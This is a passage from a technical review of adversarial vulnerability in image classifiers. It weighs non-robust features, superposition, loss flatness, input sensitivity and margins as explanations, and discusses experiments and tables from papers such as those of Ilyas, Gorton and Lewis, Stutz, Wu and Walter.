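| Nakkiran's, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His examples fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network, and a new network could not learn the correct classes from them. A network can therefore be vulnerable in ways that contribute nothing to its accuracy. The design of the attack partly explains the failure to learn, since the second term may also strengthen the features of the original class. But the attack succeeded within a limit on the size of changes that many researchers use, so such examples lie close to nearly every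 image.

The PGD rows for the L∞ norm also qualify the original result, because the new network followed the visible, shifted labels more often than the correct ones. The degree to which non-robust features outweigh visible ones therefore depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also describes a task in which vulnerability comes from overfitting. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Once it had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost all test images.

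His last objection is to the definition. For any robust feature, one can invent another with the same values on natural images but different values a tiny distance away. The invented feature counts as useful and non-robust, although inventing it reveals nothing about the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits some artificial features of a related kind, which combine a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one, but they answer that a network trained on perturbations of such features would not have classified clean images correctly.

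On the attack, Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that a network that relies on useful, non-robust features will remain vulnerable even after its defects are repaired. They also think the new results support their explanation of transfer attacks, which is that examples containing useful features fool other networks because those networks learn the same features, while examples without useful features do not fool them.

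### Usefulness under other learning tasks

All these experiments trained networks to predict labels. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks with other training tasks. They used three forms of self-supervised learning, which needs no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
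- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise from an image.

Researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. These features had been extracted from networks trained with labels. The researchers then froze each new network, trained a linear classifier on its outputs, and divided the classifier's test accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with natural images. For the learning task with the worst result, this ratio was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones.

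The pattern also held for non-robust features extracted from a contrastive network, starting from random noise. Another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy with these features, while a network trained with labels reached 18.7% and one trained on masked images reached 10.1%, which is chance level. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning tasks.

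Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one learning task and not "real" features. Their standard is stricter than the original definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label. Their results are consistent with the finding that such features raise the clean accuracy of a classifier trained with labels, but make it less likely that these features describe the objects in any general sense.

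The size of the perturbations could explain part of the difference. A network trained to fill in missing pixels reduces its loss very little by representing a pattern that barely changes the image, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly. Its failure to use non-robust features may therefore be due more to its loss than to a lack of information in those features.

### Superposition and interference

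A different account starts from how networks store features. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This is common in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, note that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to tell 1,000 classes apart using 512 dimensions.

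Overlap causes interference. If h is the layer's output, vⱼ the direction of feature j and aⱼ its strength in the current image, then measuring feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

When features overlap, the measurement of one feature also includes some interference from the others. Natural images usually contain only a few features at a time, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can make it large. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker can change each feature's strength by at most 0.1. Changing the feature itself shifts its measurement by only 0.1, but changing the other 100 in the right directions shifts it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which small changes to many pixels add up.

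This would explain how a network can be accurate on average and still fail under attack. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a similar point about computation in superposition. Its reliability guarantees average over active features drawn independently of the stored directions, and an adversary can break them.

### What the superposition experiments manipulated

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested the idea in toy models that were trained to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These models pack more features into the 20 dimensions when each feature is rarer in the data, so Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then attacked the models by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's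 length.

Vulnerability, measured by reconstruction error, rose with superposition, apart from one dip where the models stored features in opposite pairs. In the reverse experiment, models trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs had less superposition, and their features overlapped, on average, about half as much as those in ordinary models.

The first experiment changed superposition indirectly, by changing how rare the features were, which also changed the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. The adversarially trained models partly support the effect, because their superposition fell while the data stayed the same. But they were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so something else, such as the arrangement of the overlaps, must matter too.

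In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could manipulate only robustness, which they did by using Salman and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. No one can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output using a small number of learned features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features. In the last layer, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

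This is much weaker evidence than the toy models provide. The networks trained with larger budgets are also less accurate on clean images, and a network that distinguishes fewer things may have fewer features to store. That would make its outputs easier to rebuild whether or not interference causes adversarial examples. Attacked images may activate more features because they are unlike the autoencoders' training images. The paper also lists layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which belong to a ResNet-50, so its description of the experiment contains at least one error.

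Stevinson and colleagues (2026) controlled compression more directly. In their synthetic task, each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The researchers calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30.

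That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best perturbation in a linear network always follows the gradient, with or without superposition, and PGD follows it too. Superposition changes the gradient by adding evidence for classes unrelated to the correct answer or the target. The transfer results are stronger evidence. Attacks transferred between networks only 5% of the time when the networks' class directions were arranged differently, but up to 98% when the arrangements were similar.

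Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, another common kind of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image collections, inserting a narrow layer before the final classification. Successful attacks on these networks also showed the predicted structure. This extends the account beyond toy models, but only to networks that the researchers had deliberately compressed. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

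*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that a formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition is the cause. It also describes experiments in which resistance to ordinary image corruption tracked clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low and almost flat.

### A price of accuracy or of limited representation

If non-robust features cause adversarial vulnerability, making a network robust means giving up some accuracy, but the experiments do not measure how much. The 43.7% figure is the accuracy a network can reach by learning from the perturbations when the visible content misleads it. The loss in accuracy from robustness depends on how much non-robust features add once a network already uses the robust ones. In the first experiment, the adversarially trained network was 4.4 percentage points less accurate on clean images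 than the standard one, and some of that gap probably comes from limited data and capacity.

Robustness may not require any loss of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task with two features that each predict the label, one of them non-robust. Standard training uses both and produces a vulnerable classifier, while robust training ignores the non-robust feature and still classifies everything correctly. It is not known whether real images are like this or like the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, in which many weak features add accuracy that no robust classifier can match.

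If superposition is the cause, networks are vulnerable because they have limited room to represent features. Gorton and Lewis call the resulting trade-off fundamental, because a network that stores fewer overlapping features can do less with the same number of dimensions. But this holds only for a network of fixed size. A larger one could store the same features with less overlap, which fits Salman and colleagues' finding that wider networks lose less clean accuracy under adversarial training. Wide networks still have almost no robustness after standard training, though, and this may be because they use the extra room to store more features instead of separating the ones they have.

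The two accounts are compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from attacked images with wrong labels because interference activates combinations of useful features. To separate the accounts, an experimenter would have to reduce the overlap between features in a realistic network while keeping its data and features the same. If the network stayed equally vulnerable, superposition could not be the main cause. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images already suggests that superposition is not the only cause. The task has a single pattern to store, yet a standard network still became vulnerable when it fitted wrong labels.

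## Flatness of the loss as a proposed common cause

Non-robust features and superposition explain adversarial vulnerability by what a network represents. Other research looks at the flatness of the network's loss, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Many researchers associate flatness with good generalisation, and some hope that it also brings adversarial robustness, which would make it a common cause of both. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) argue that this hope is only partly justified, because flatness protects a network only in a small neighbourhood of each input.

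### Flat minima and generalisation

Training finds weights that give a low loss on the training images. The test loss is a slightly different function of the same weights, so its minimum is usually near the one that training found, but not exactly there. This shift raises the test loss only a little if the loss is flat around the training minimum, but if the minimum is narrow, even a small shift can make the test loss much higher than the training loss.

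Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1994 that flat minima correspond to simpler models, which should generalise better. Keskar and colleagues added evidence in 2017, finding that training on small batches of images tends to reach flatter minima and lower test error than training on large batches.

Foret and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in 2020, called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss at that point. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, give the guarantee behind it, which holds with high probability over the choice of training data:

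expected loss(w) ≤ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of training loss(w + v) + h(‖w‖² / ρ²)

Here w is the vector of weights, v is a change to them, ρ is the largest allowed length of that change, and h is an increasing function. The first term on the right is small at a flat minimum with a low training loss. But the inequality gives only an upper bound, so a network at a sharp minimum may still generalise well.

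### Objections to sharpness as an explanation

Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that sharpness can change while the network's function stays the same. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values alone. Multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 doesn't change such a network's outputs. But it divides the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the enlarged weights by 100 and multiplies those for the shrunken weights by 100.

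The matrix of these second derivatives is called the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue is a common measure of sharpness. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rescaled an adversarially trained network to make its weights larger or smaller. The largest eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 with larger weights and rose to 7,936 with smaller ones, but robustness did not change.

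Measuring each weight change relative to the size of the weights in its layer avoids this problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues raised a different objection in 2023. They found that sharpness often reflects training settings more than generalisation. Flatness and accuracy could then be correlated because one setting, such as the learning rate, affects both.

### From changes in weights to changes in inputs

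It is not obvious that flatness should affect adversarial robustness, since an attacker changes the input and leaves the weights alone. The usual argument starts from a linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Changing the input by δ gives

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

Changing the weights by V instead gives (W + V)x = Wx + Vx. The outputs are equal if Vx = Wδ, and one choice of V that always works is

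V = W δ xᵀ / ‖x‖²

This V is no larger relative to W than δ is relative to x. So if changing these weights by up to 1% cannot raise the loss on an image by much, changing the image by up to 1% cannot either.

The argument has two gaps. V depends on the image, but flatness measures usually apply one weight change to all images and average the loss. A weight change chosen for one image may greatly raise the loss on that image and hardly affect the average.

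The equivalence also holds only for the layer that receives the perturbed input. A later layer receives the output of the layers before it, and nonlinear layers can turn a tiny change in the image into a large one. Flatness in a later layer therefore helps only if the earlier layers do not amplify small changes too much. Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position in the image, so there may be no weight change that matches a given δ.

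### Flatness of the robust loss

Stutz and colleagues looked for a relation between flatness and robust generalisation in adversarially trained networks. They measured the flatness of the robust loss, meaning the loss on attacked images:

average over ν of robust loss(w + ν) − robust loss(w)

Here ν is a random change to the weights, up to half the size of each layer's weights. A lower value of the measure means a flatter loss. They also computed a worst-case version, which searches for the most harmful weight change but limits it to 0.075% of the size of each layer's weights. In both versions, they generated new adversarial examples after changing the weights, because examples made for the original weights would make the loss look flatter than it is.

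Across ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training and perturbations of up to 8/255, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images. The correlation for worst-case sharpness was only 0.54. Within a single training run, the loss also became sharper as robust overfitting set in.

The next table gives some of Stutz and colleagues' results. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, and sharpness is measured at the end of training.

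| Method | Average-case sharpness | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

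Flatter networks tend to be more robust at the end of training, but the relation is weaker for robust accuracy than for robust loss. The rank correlation between average-case sharpness and error under AutoAttack is about 0.72, calculated from the published figures for the 19 methods in the full table.

Part of the higher correlation with robust loss may come from confidence. A network that is very confident in its wrong answers has a high robust loss, and small changes to its weights can also shift that loss substantially. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, almost halved the average-case sharpness but raised robust accuracy at the end of training by only 1.6 points. With 1,000 test images, a difference that small could be due to chance.

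Early stopping removes most of the differences in robust accuracy. Plain adversarial training then comes within about a percentage point of adversarial weight perturbation and TRADES, and beats Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat minima. Much of the relation between flatness and robustness in the table therefore reflects differences in robust overfitting. However, Stutz and colleagues also found that early stopping leads to flatter minima, and that early-stopped networks from the RobustBench leaderboard were both flatter and more robust than their own. The leaderboard networks had other advantages, though, since most were larger and some had extra data.

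Flatness can be a common cause only if the same kind of flatness matters for both clean and robust generalisation. But Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness of the robust loss, and they say one cannot expect flatness of the clean loss to correlate with robustness. Their results therefore support the much narrower claim that flatness of the robust loss is linked to robust generalisation.

### Flattening the loss during adversarial training

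To test whether flatness improves robustness, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, changed it directly. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), adds an attack on the weights to the usual attack on the images:

min over w of max over v of average over images of max over allowed δ of L(w + v, x + δ, y)

The weight change v may be at most a small fraction of each layer's weights, 0.5% in their main experiments. Each training step has three parts:

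1. PGD attacks a batch of images.
2. One gradient step changes the weights so as to raise the loss on the attacked batch.
3. The method computes the normal update at these altered weights, applies it, and then removes the alteration.

This takes about 8% longer than ordinary adversarial training. Wu, Xia and Wang added it to five existing methods and tested wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255.

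| Method | Clean accuracy, without AWP | Clean accuracy, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other images | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| Robust self-training | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

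Robust accuracy under a strong attack at the usual perturbation size rises in every row, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The figures are probably slightly too high, because Wu, Xia and Wang reported results from the checkpoint that did best on the test images. The gain is smallest for robust self-training, which has less overfitting to remove because it trains on extra images.

Clean accuracy rises in three rows and falls in two. Flattening the robust loss therefore improves robust accuracy but does not reliably improve clean accuracy, which only weakly supports flatness as a common cause.

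Two other results show that flatness is not enough even for robust accuracy. A flat loss narrows the robust generalisation gap, but this does not help much if the network also does badly on the training images. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods Wu, Xia and Wang first compared, but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had not yet learned to resist attacks well on its training images. They also tried random weight changes instead of adversarial ones. These had to be as large as the weights to make the loss about as flat as AWP did, and changes that large made the network so hard to train that robust accuracy fell.

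### The weight-curvature index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine sharpness with the size of the weights:

WCI = sum over layers k of √( ‖W_k‖² · Tr(H_k) )

Here W_k is the weight matrix of layer k, and Tr(H_k) is the sum of the second derivatives of the robust loss with respect to each weight in that layer. Taking the product addresses the objection about rescaling whole layers. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 changes ‖W_k‖² in each layer by a factor of 100 and Tr(H_k) by the inverse factor, so the index stays the same.

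Xu and Zhang derived the index from an upper bound on the robust generalisation gap, after simplifying the bound with assumptions about the weights and the shape of the loss. They then adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The index and the gap followed similar trends during training, especially once robust overfitting began.

They also used the index to control the learning rate, adjusting it after epoch 100 whenever the index exceeded a threshold. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 46.35% to 52.98%, but the best robust accuracy during training only from 53.04% to 53.80%. Like early stopping, the method mainly prevents robust accuracy from declining late in training. Clean accuracy at the end fell from 84.81% to 83.42%.

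It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from the index. Thresholds from 10 to 100 gave similar results, so a schedule that just adjusts the learning rate at the right time might work as well. The main results also do not include AutoAttack, and a stronger attack could remove a gain as small as the 0.8 points at the peak. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that the index requires a lot of computation and fluctuates widely during training. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues, who tested many measures on more than 1,300 models and found none that predicts robust generalisation perfectly.

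### Sharpness-aware minimisation without attacks

The methods above all train on attacked images. If flatness by itself produces robustness, SAM should make a network more robust even with standard training. Wei and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18, using a ten-step PGD attack with much smaller budgets than usual. In the table, ρ is the size of the weight change that SAM allows, and the last row for each dataset shows a network trained on attacks with a budget of 1/255.

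| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 78.0% | 19.6% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% |
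| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 73.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% |

Among the experiments on flatness, the best evidence for a common cause is that SAM improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, however, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased accuracy under attack at 1/255 by 11 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

The robustness of SAM networks is also slight. On CIFAR-10, the best one had 15.6% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so it is at most 15.6% at the usual 8/255, and probably close to zero. Even the gains at small budgets are uncertain because Wei and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

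Wei and colleagues explain the gains through robust and non-robust features. In a simple model with one robust feature and many weak, non-robust ones, they prove that SAM and adversarial training both give the robust feature more weight than standard training does. For SAM, this increase is proportional to the square of the allowed parameter change, so it is small when that change is small, which fits the modest gains in real networks. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also attributes SAM's robustness to the network implicitly learning robust features.

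### Relative sharpness and its limits

Walter and colleagues worked out how much robustness one measure of flatness can guarantee. They split a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a last linear layer with weights w, which turns those numbers into one score (logit) per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities p_j. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the relative sharpness of the last layer at a single image is

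κ = ‖w‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) · ‖φ(x)‖²

The first factor is the squared size of the weights, and the last is the squared size of the features. The middle factor depends on confidence and approaches zero as the probability of any one class approaches 1. Because the formula does not include the true label, a confident wrong answer looks as flat as a confident right one if the features are equally large.

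To connect κ with attacks, suppose an attacker changes the image by at most δ in L2 length. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L, the features change by at most Lδ. If the features have length at least r, their relative change is at most Lδ/r, and because the last layer is linear, a relative change of the same size in w has the same effect. Walter and colleagues then expanded the loss around w up to its third derivatives and obtained

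increase in loss ≤ (δ² L² / 2r²) · κ + (δ³ L⁶ / 24r³) · k · m

Here k is the number of classes and m is the number of features. The bound assumes that inputs have length at most 1 and that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, where its first derivative is zero.

Lower sharpness makes the first term smaller but leaves the second unchanged. If κ falls to zero, the largest perturbation for which the bound keeps the increase in loss below ε is

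δ = (r / L²) · (24ε / km)^(1/3)

so the guaranteed radius stops growing. For example, take ten classes, 512 features and r = L = 10. If the clean loss is close to zero, an increase of less than ln 2, or about 0.69, leaves the true class with a probability above one half, so the label cannot flip. The formula then guarantees a radius of only about 0.015, or 1.5% of the length of an input of length 1, even if the loss is perfectly flat. By comparison, shifting every value of a typical CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes it by about 6% of its length.

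Walter and colleagues did not intend their bound to be tight, so a flat network may be robust even when the bound guarantees little robustness. Stronger evidence comes from changing a network's sharpness in a way that cannot affect its robustness.

### Rescaling the last layer

Multiplying all the weights of the last layer by the same positive number multiplies every logit by that number. The largest logit stays the largest, so every predicted label stays the same, for both clean and attacked images. But the network's confidence changes, and relative sharpness changes with it.

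If there are two classes and the correct logit is 10 higher than the other on a clean image, the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.99995, and the confidence factor is about 0.00009. Multiplying the last layer by 0.25 reduces the gap to 2.5 and the probability to 0.924, which raises the confidence factor to 0.14, about 1,544 times its original value. Since ‖w‖² falls by a factor of 16, relative sharpness rises by a factor of 1,544/16, or about 96.5.

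Suppose an allowed perturbation changes the original gap from 10 to −2, which flips the label. The table shows the effect of rescaling the network for this image. Relative sharpness is measured at the clean image and set to 1 for the original network.

| Last layer multiplied by | Clean gap | Relative sharpness | Gap under attack | Clean loss | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 96.5 | −0.5 | 0.079 | 0.97 |
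| 1 | 10 | 1 | −2 | 0.00005 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0002 | −4 | almost 0 | 4.02 |

Every perturbation that flips the label in the original network, including this one, flips it in all three networks. Relative sharpness varies by a factor of more than 500,000, while clean and robust accuracy stay the same. The flattest network has the highest loss under attack because it is the most confident in its wrong answer.

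Dinh and colleagues raised a different objection, based on a rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Rescaling the last layer changes the probabilities and the loss, so a flatness measure that is unaffected by their rescaling can still be affected by this one.

Walter and colleagues rescaled the last layers of trained networks in the same way. They first ran a very weak attack on a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.025 instead of the usual 0.5. The original network kept 90.33% accuracy under this attack. When they multiplied the last layer by larger numbers, the loss stayed almost constant over more of the attack's path before suddenly rising. Images with lower relative sharpness tended to have wider flat regions, although this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that images far from the decision boundary get more confident predictions,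 so their low sharpness is a result of the distance rather than its cause.

They then used PGD at 8/255. When they multiplied the last layer by 100, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 93%, the same as the original network's clean accuracy. The network only appeared robust, because the loss had become so flat that PGD had no useful gradient to follow, as in the defence that Croce and Hein broke. Adversarial examples made for the original network still fooled the rescaled networks every time.

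### Sharpness along an attack

Walter and colleagues also tracked relative sharpness while PGD moved an image, keeping the weights fixed. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The confidence factor explains this pattern. With two classes, it is largest at the decision boundary, where the logits are equal, and it is the same at a logit gap of −10 as at a gap of 10. As the attack pushes the image further into the wrong class, the network therefore becomes confident again and the loss becomes flat.

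*The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, called these flat regions of confident errors "uncanny valleys". These valleys appeared in four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, perhaps because the networks were less confident about them.

Adversarial training moved the valleys further from the clean images, so attacks needed more steps or a larger budget to reach them. Networks trained with budgets above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions during the attacks. On this measure, more robust networks can therefore look sharper under attack than fragile ones.

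The differences in sharpness might help detect attacks. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from attacked images with 92% accuracy. But an attacker who knew the threshold could stop the attack at a point where the network is about as confident as it is on clean images.

### What remains open for other measures

The rescaling argument refutes the claim that low relative sharpness is enough to make a network robust. It counts equally against using relative sharpness alone to explain clean accuracy, which rescaling also leaves unchanged. It does not rule out a correlation among networks trained in practice, because people do not normally multiply the last layer by 100. Nor does it contradict the gains from adversarial weight perturbation, which changes what the network learns as well as how confident it is.

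Walter and colleagues argue that the problem extends to other measures based on the Hessian. In a ReLU network made of linear and convolutional layers, the second derivatives in earlier layers all come from those at the output, so if confidence makes the curvature vanish at the output, it vanishes in every layer. This argument does not cover transformers, whose attention layers can add curvature of their own.

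They also state that any sharpness score that grows at most polynomially with the size of the weights and the Hessian falls to zero as the last layer's weights grow. As written, the condition is too weak, because a score that always equals 1 meets it and never falls. The conclusion holds for scores bounded by a power of the weights times a positive power of the Hessian, which include relative sharpness and each layer's term in the weight-curvature index. Raising confidence can therefore also make the index small, at least when it is computed on images the network classifies with a clear margin.

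The average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues differs in using large weight changes and the loss on attacked images. High confidence does not necessarily make this measure small and may make it larger. In the two-class example, doubling the last layer raises the loss under attack from 2.13 to 4.02 without changing any predicted label. Confidence could therefore still account for part of the correlation between this measure and robust loss.

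A fairer test would compare networks with the same confidence but different flatness, for example by rescaling each network's last layer so that all have the same average confidence on clean images. Walter and colleagues call for measures that separate the stability of the feature extractor from the confidence of the last layer. If such a measure predicted both clean and robust accuracy, and if training that lowered it improved both, flatness would again be a serious candidate for a common cause.

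## Input sensitivity, margins and complexity in trained networks

Flatness describes how a network responds to changes in its weights, but an attacker changes the input. Input sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input does, is therefore a more direct candidate for a common cause of generalisation and robustness. A network with low enough sensitivity has no adversarial examples, almost by definition, so the open question is whether low sensitivity also leads to good generalisation. Researchers have measured sensitivity and related properties in thousands of trained networks, and the measures that predict generalisation mostly do not predict robustness.

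### The Jacobian norm

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets. In most comparisons they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly, so any difference in test accuracy was a difference in generalisation.

Their main measure uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives in which J_ij is the rate at which the probability of class i changes with pixel j. They reduced the table to one number per image, the Frobenius norm, and averaged it over test images:

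‖J‖ = √( Σ J_ij² ), summed over all classes i and pixels j

Networks with a smaller norm tended to generalise better across a wide range of widths, depths, learning rates and batch sizes. Training on random labels, or computing each update from the whole training set, harmed generalisation and raised the norm. Data augmentation and ReLU units improved generalisation and lowered the norm. The norm at a single test image also helped predict how well the network would do on that image.

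A network's sensitivity to its input depends on where it is measured. Novak and colleagues followed closed paths through input space and found that an MNIST network was much less sensitive near its training images than away from them. This may explain why the number of weights is a poor guide to complexity. Of 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, the one that generalised best had the maximum number of weights.

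Like relative sharpness, the norm depends on confidence, so multiplying the last layer by a large number would lower the norm on most images without changing any predicted label. A low norm may therefore just indicate an easy image, which the network usually classifies correctly. Novak and colleagues also tried the derivatives of the logits, which do not shrink as confidence grows, and found that they predicted test performance less well.

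### Average and worst-case perturbations

Adding random noise with a small variance ε to every pixel produces an expected squared change of about ε‖J‖² in the output. The Jacobian norm therefore measures average-case sensitivity, which Novak and colleagues distinguish from sensitivity to adversarial examples.

A linear classifier shows how far apart the average and the worst case can be. Let its score be w · x, where x has d pixel values, and change x by a perturbation of length r. The worst perturbation points along w and moves the score by r‖w‖. A random perturbation spreads its length over d perpendicular directions, only one of which affects the score, so it typically moves the score by

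r‖w‖ / √d

For a linear score with weight vector w, the worst perturbation changes the score about √d times as much as a random one of the same length. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, that ratio is about 55. If ‖w‖ is 1, the image's score is 0.2 above the decision boundary, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.5, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 0.5 and changes the label. A random perturbation of the same length moves the score by about 0.009, which is about 22 times too small to change the label.

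The average is still informative. In the linear case, both kinds of sensitivity are proportional to ‖w‖, so they rank classifiers in the same order. But even the least sensitive classifier may not be robust. Halving ‖w‖ in the example halves both effects, but the worst perturbation still lowers the score by 0.25, which is enough to change the label. A set of networks could therefore differ widely in Jacobian norm and all have a robust accuracy of zero.

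In deep networks, even the ranking can differ, because the Jacobian describes the output only for tiny changes to the input, while an attack within the usual budget can cross many linear regions with different slopes. A very confident network may be almost flat at the image and steep a short distance away.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, used a worst-case measure instead. For each output, they bounded the highest and lowest values that any allowed perturbation could produce, then multiplied the widths of these ranges to get a volume. Adding this volume to the training loss made networks more robust without a significant rise in classification error. Exact bounds can take hours to compute, so they trained with looser bounds that are faster to compute. The volume is an imperfect measure of robustness because it can be small even when one output changes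 a great deal, if another hardly changes.

### Margins in the input and in hidden layers

An image's input margin is its distance from the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For an L2 budget ε, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a margin greater than ε. If networks with large input margins also generalised well, measuring the margin would predict both robustness and generalisation.

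Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested this on 550 image classifiers from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. The competition had eight tasks, each with many networks trained on the same images under different settings. All the networks had a training loss near zero, so ranking them by generalisation gap is nearly the same as ranking by test accuracy. Mouton et al. averaged each network's margin over up to 5,000 training images and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by test accuracy.

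Finding the exact margin of a deep network is intractable, so they used a linear approximation:

margin ≈ ( f_i(x) − f_j(x) ) / ‖ ∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x) ‖

Here f_i is the score of the correct class and f_j the score of another class. The numerator is the output margin, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change in the image can close the gap between the two scores. Applying the same formula to the output of a hidden layer gives a hidden margin, which measures how far that layer's representation is from a point where the predicted class changes.

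Input margins did not predict generalisation on most of the tasks. The crude approximation is unlikely to be the reason, because a more careful iterative search for the boundary gave worse predictions. Margins measured in hidden layers predicted generalisation better, especially those in the first hidden layer, but they don't measure robustness directly because the layers before them may amplify a small change in the image.

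Mouton and colleagues report that Elsayed and colleagues trained networks with a loss that enlarged both input and hidden margins, but test accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Margins along directions of high variance

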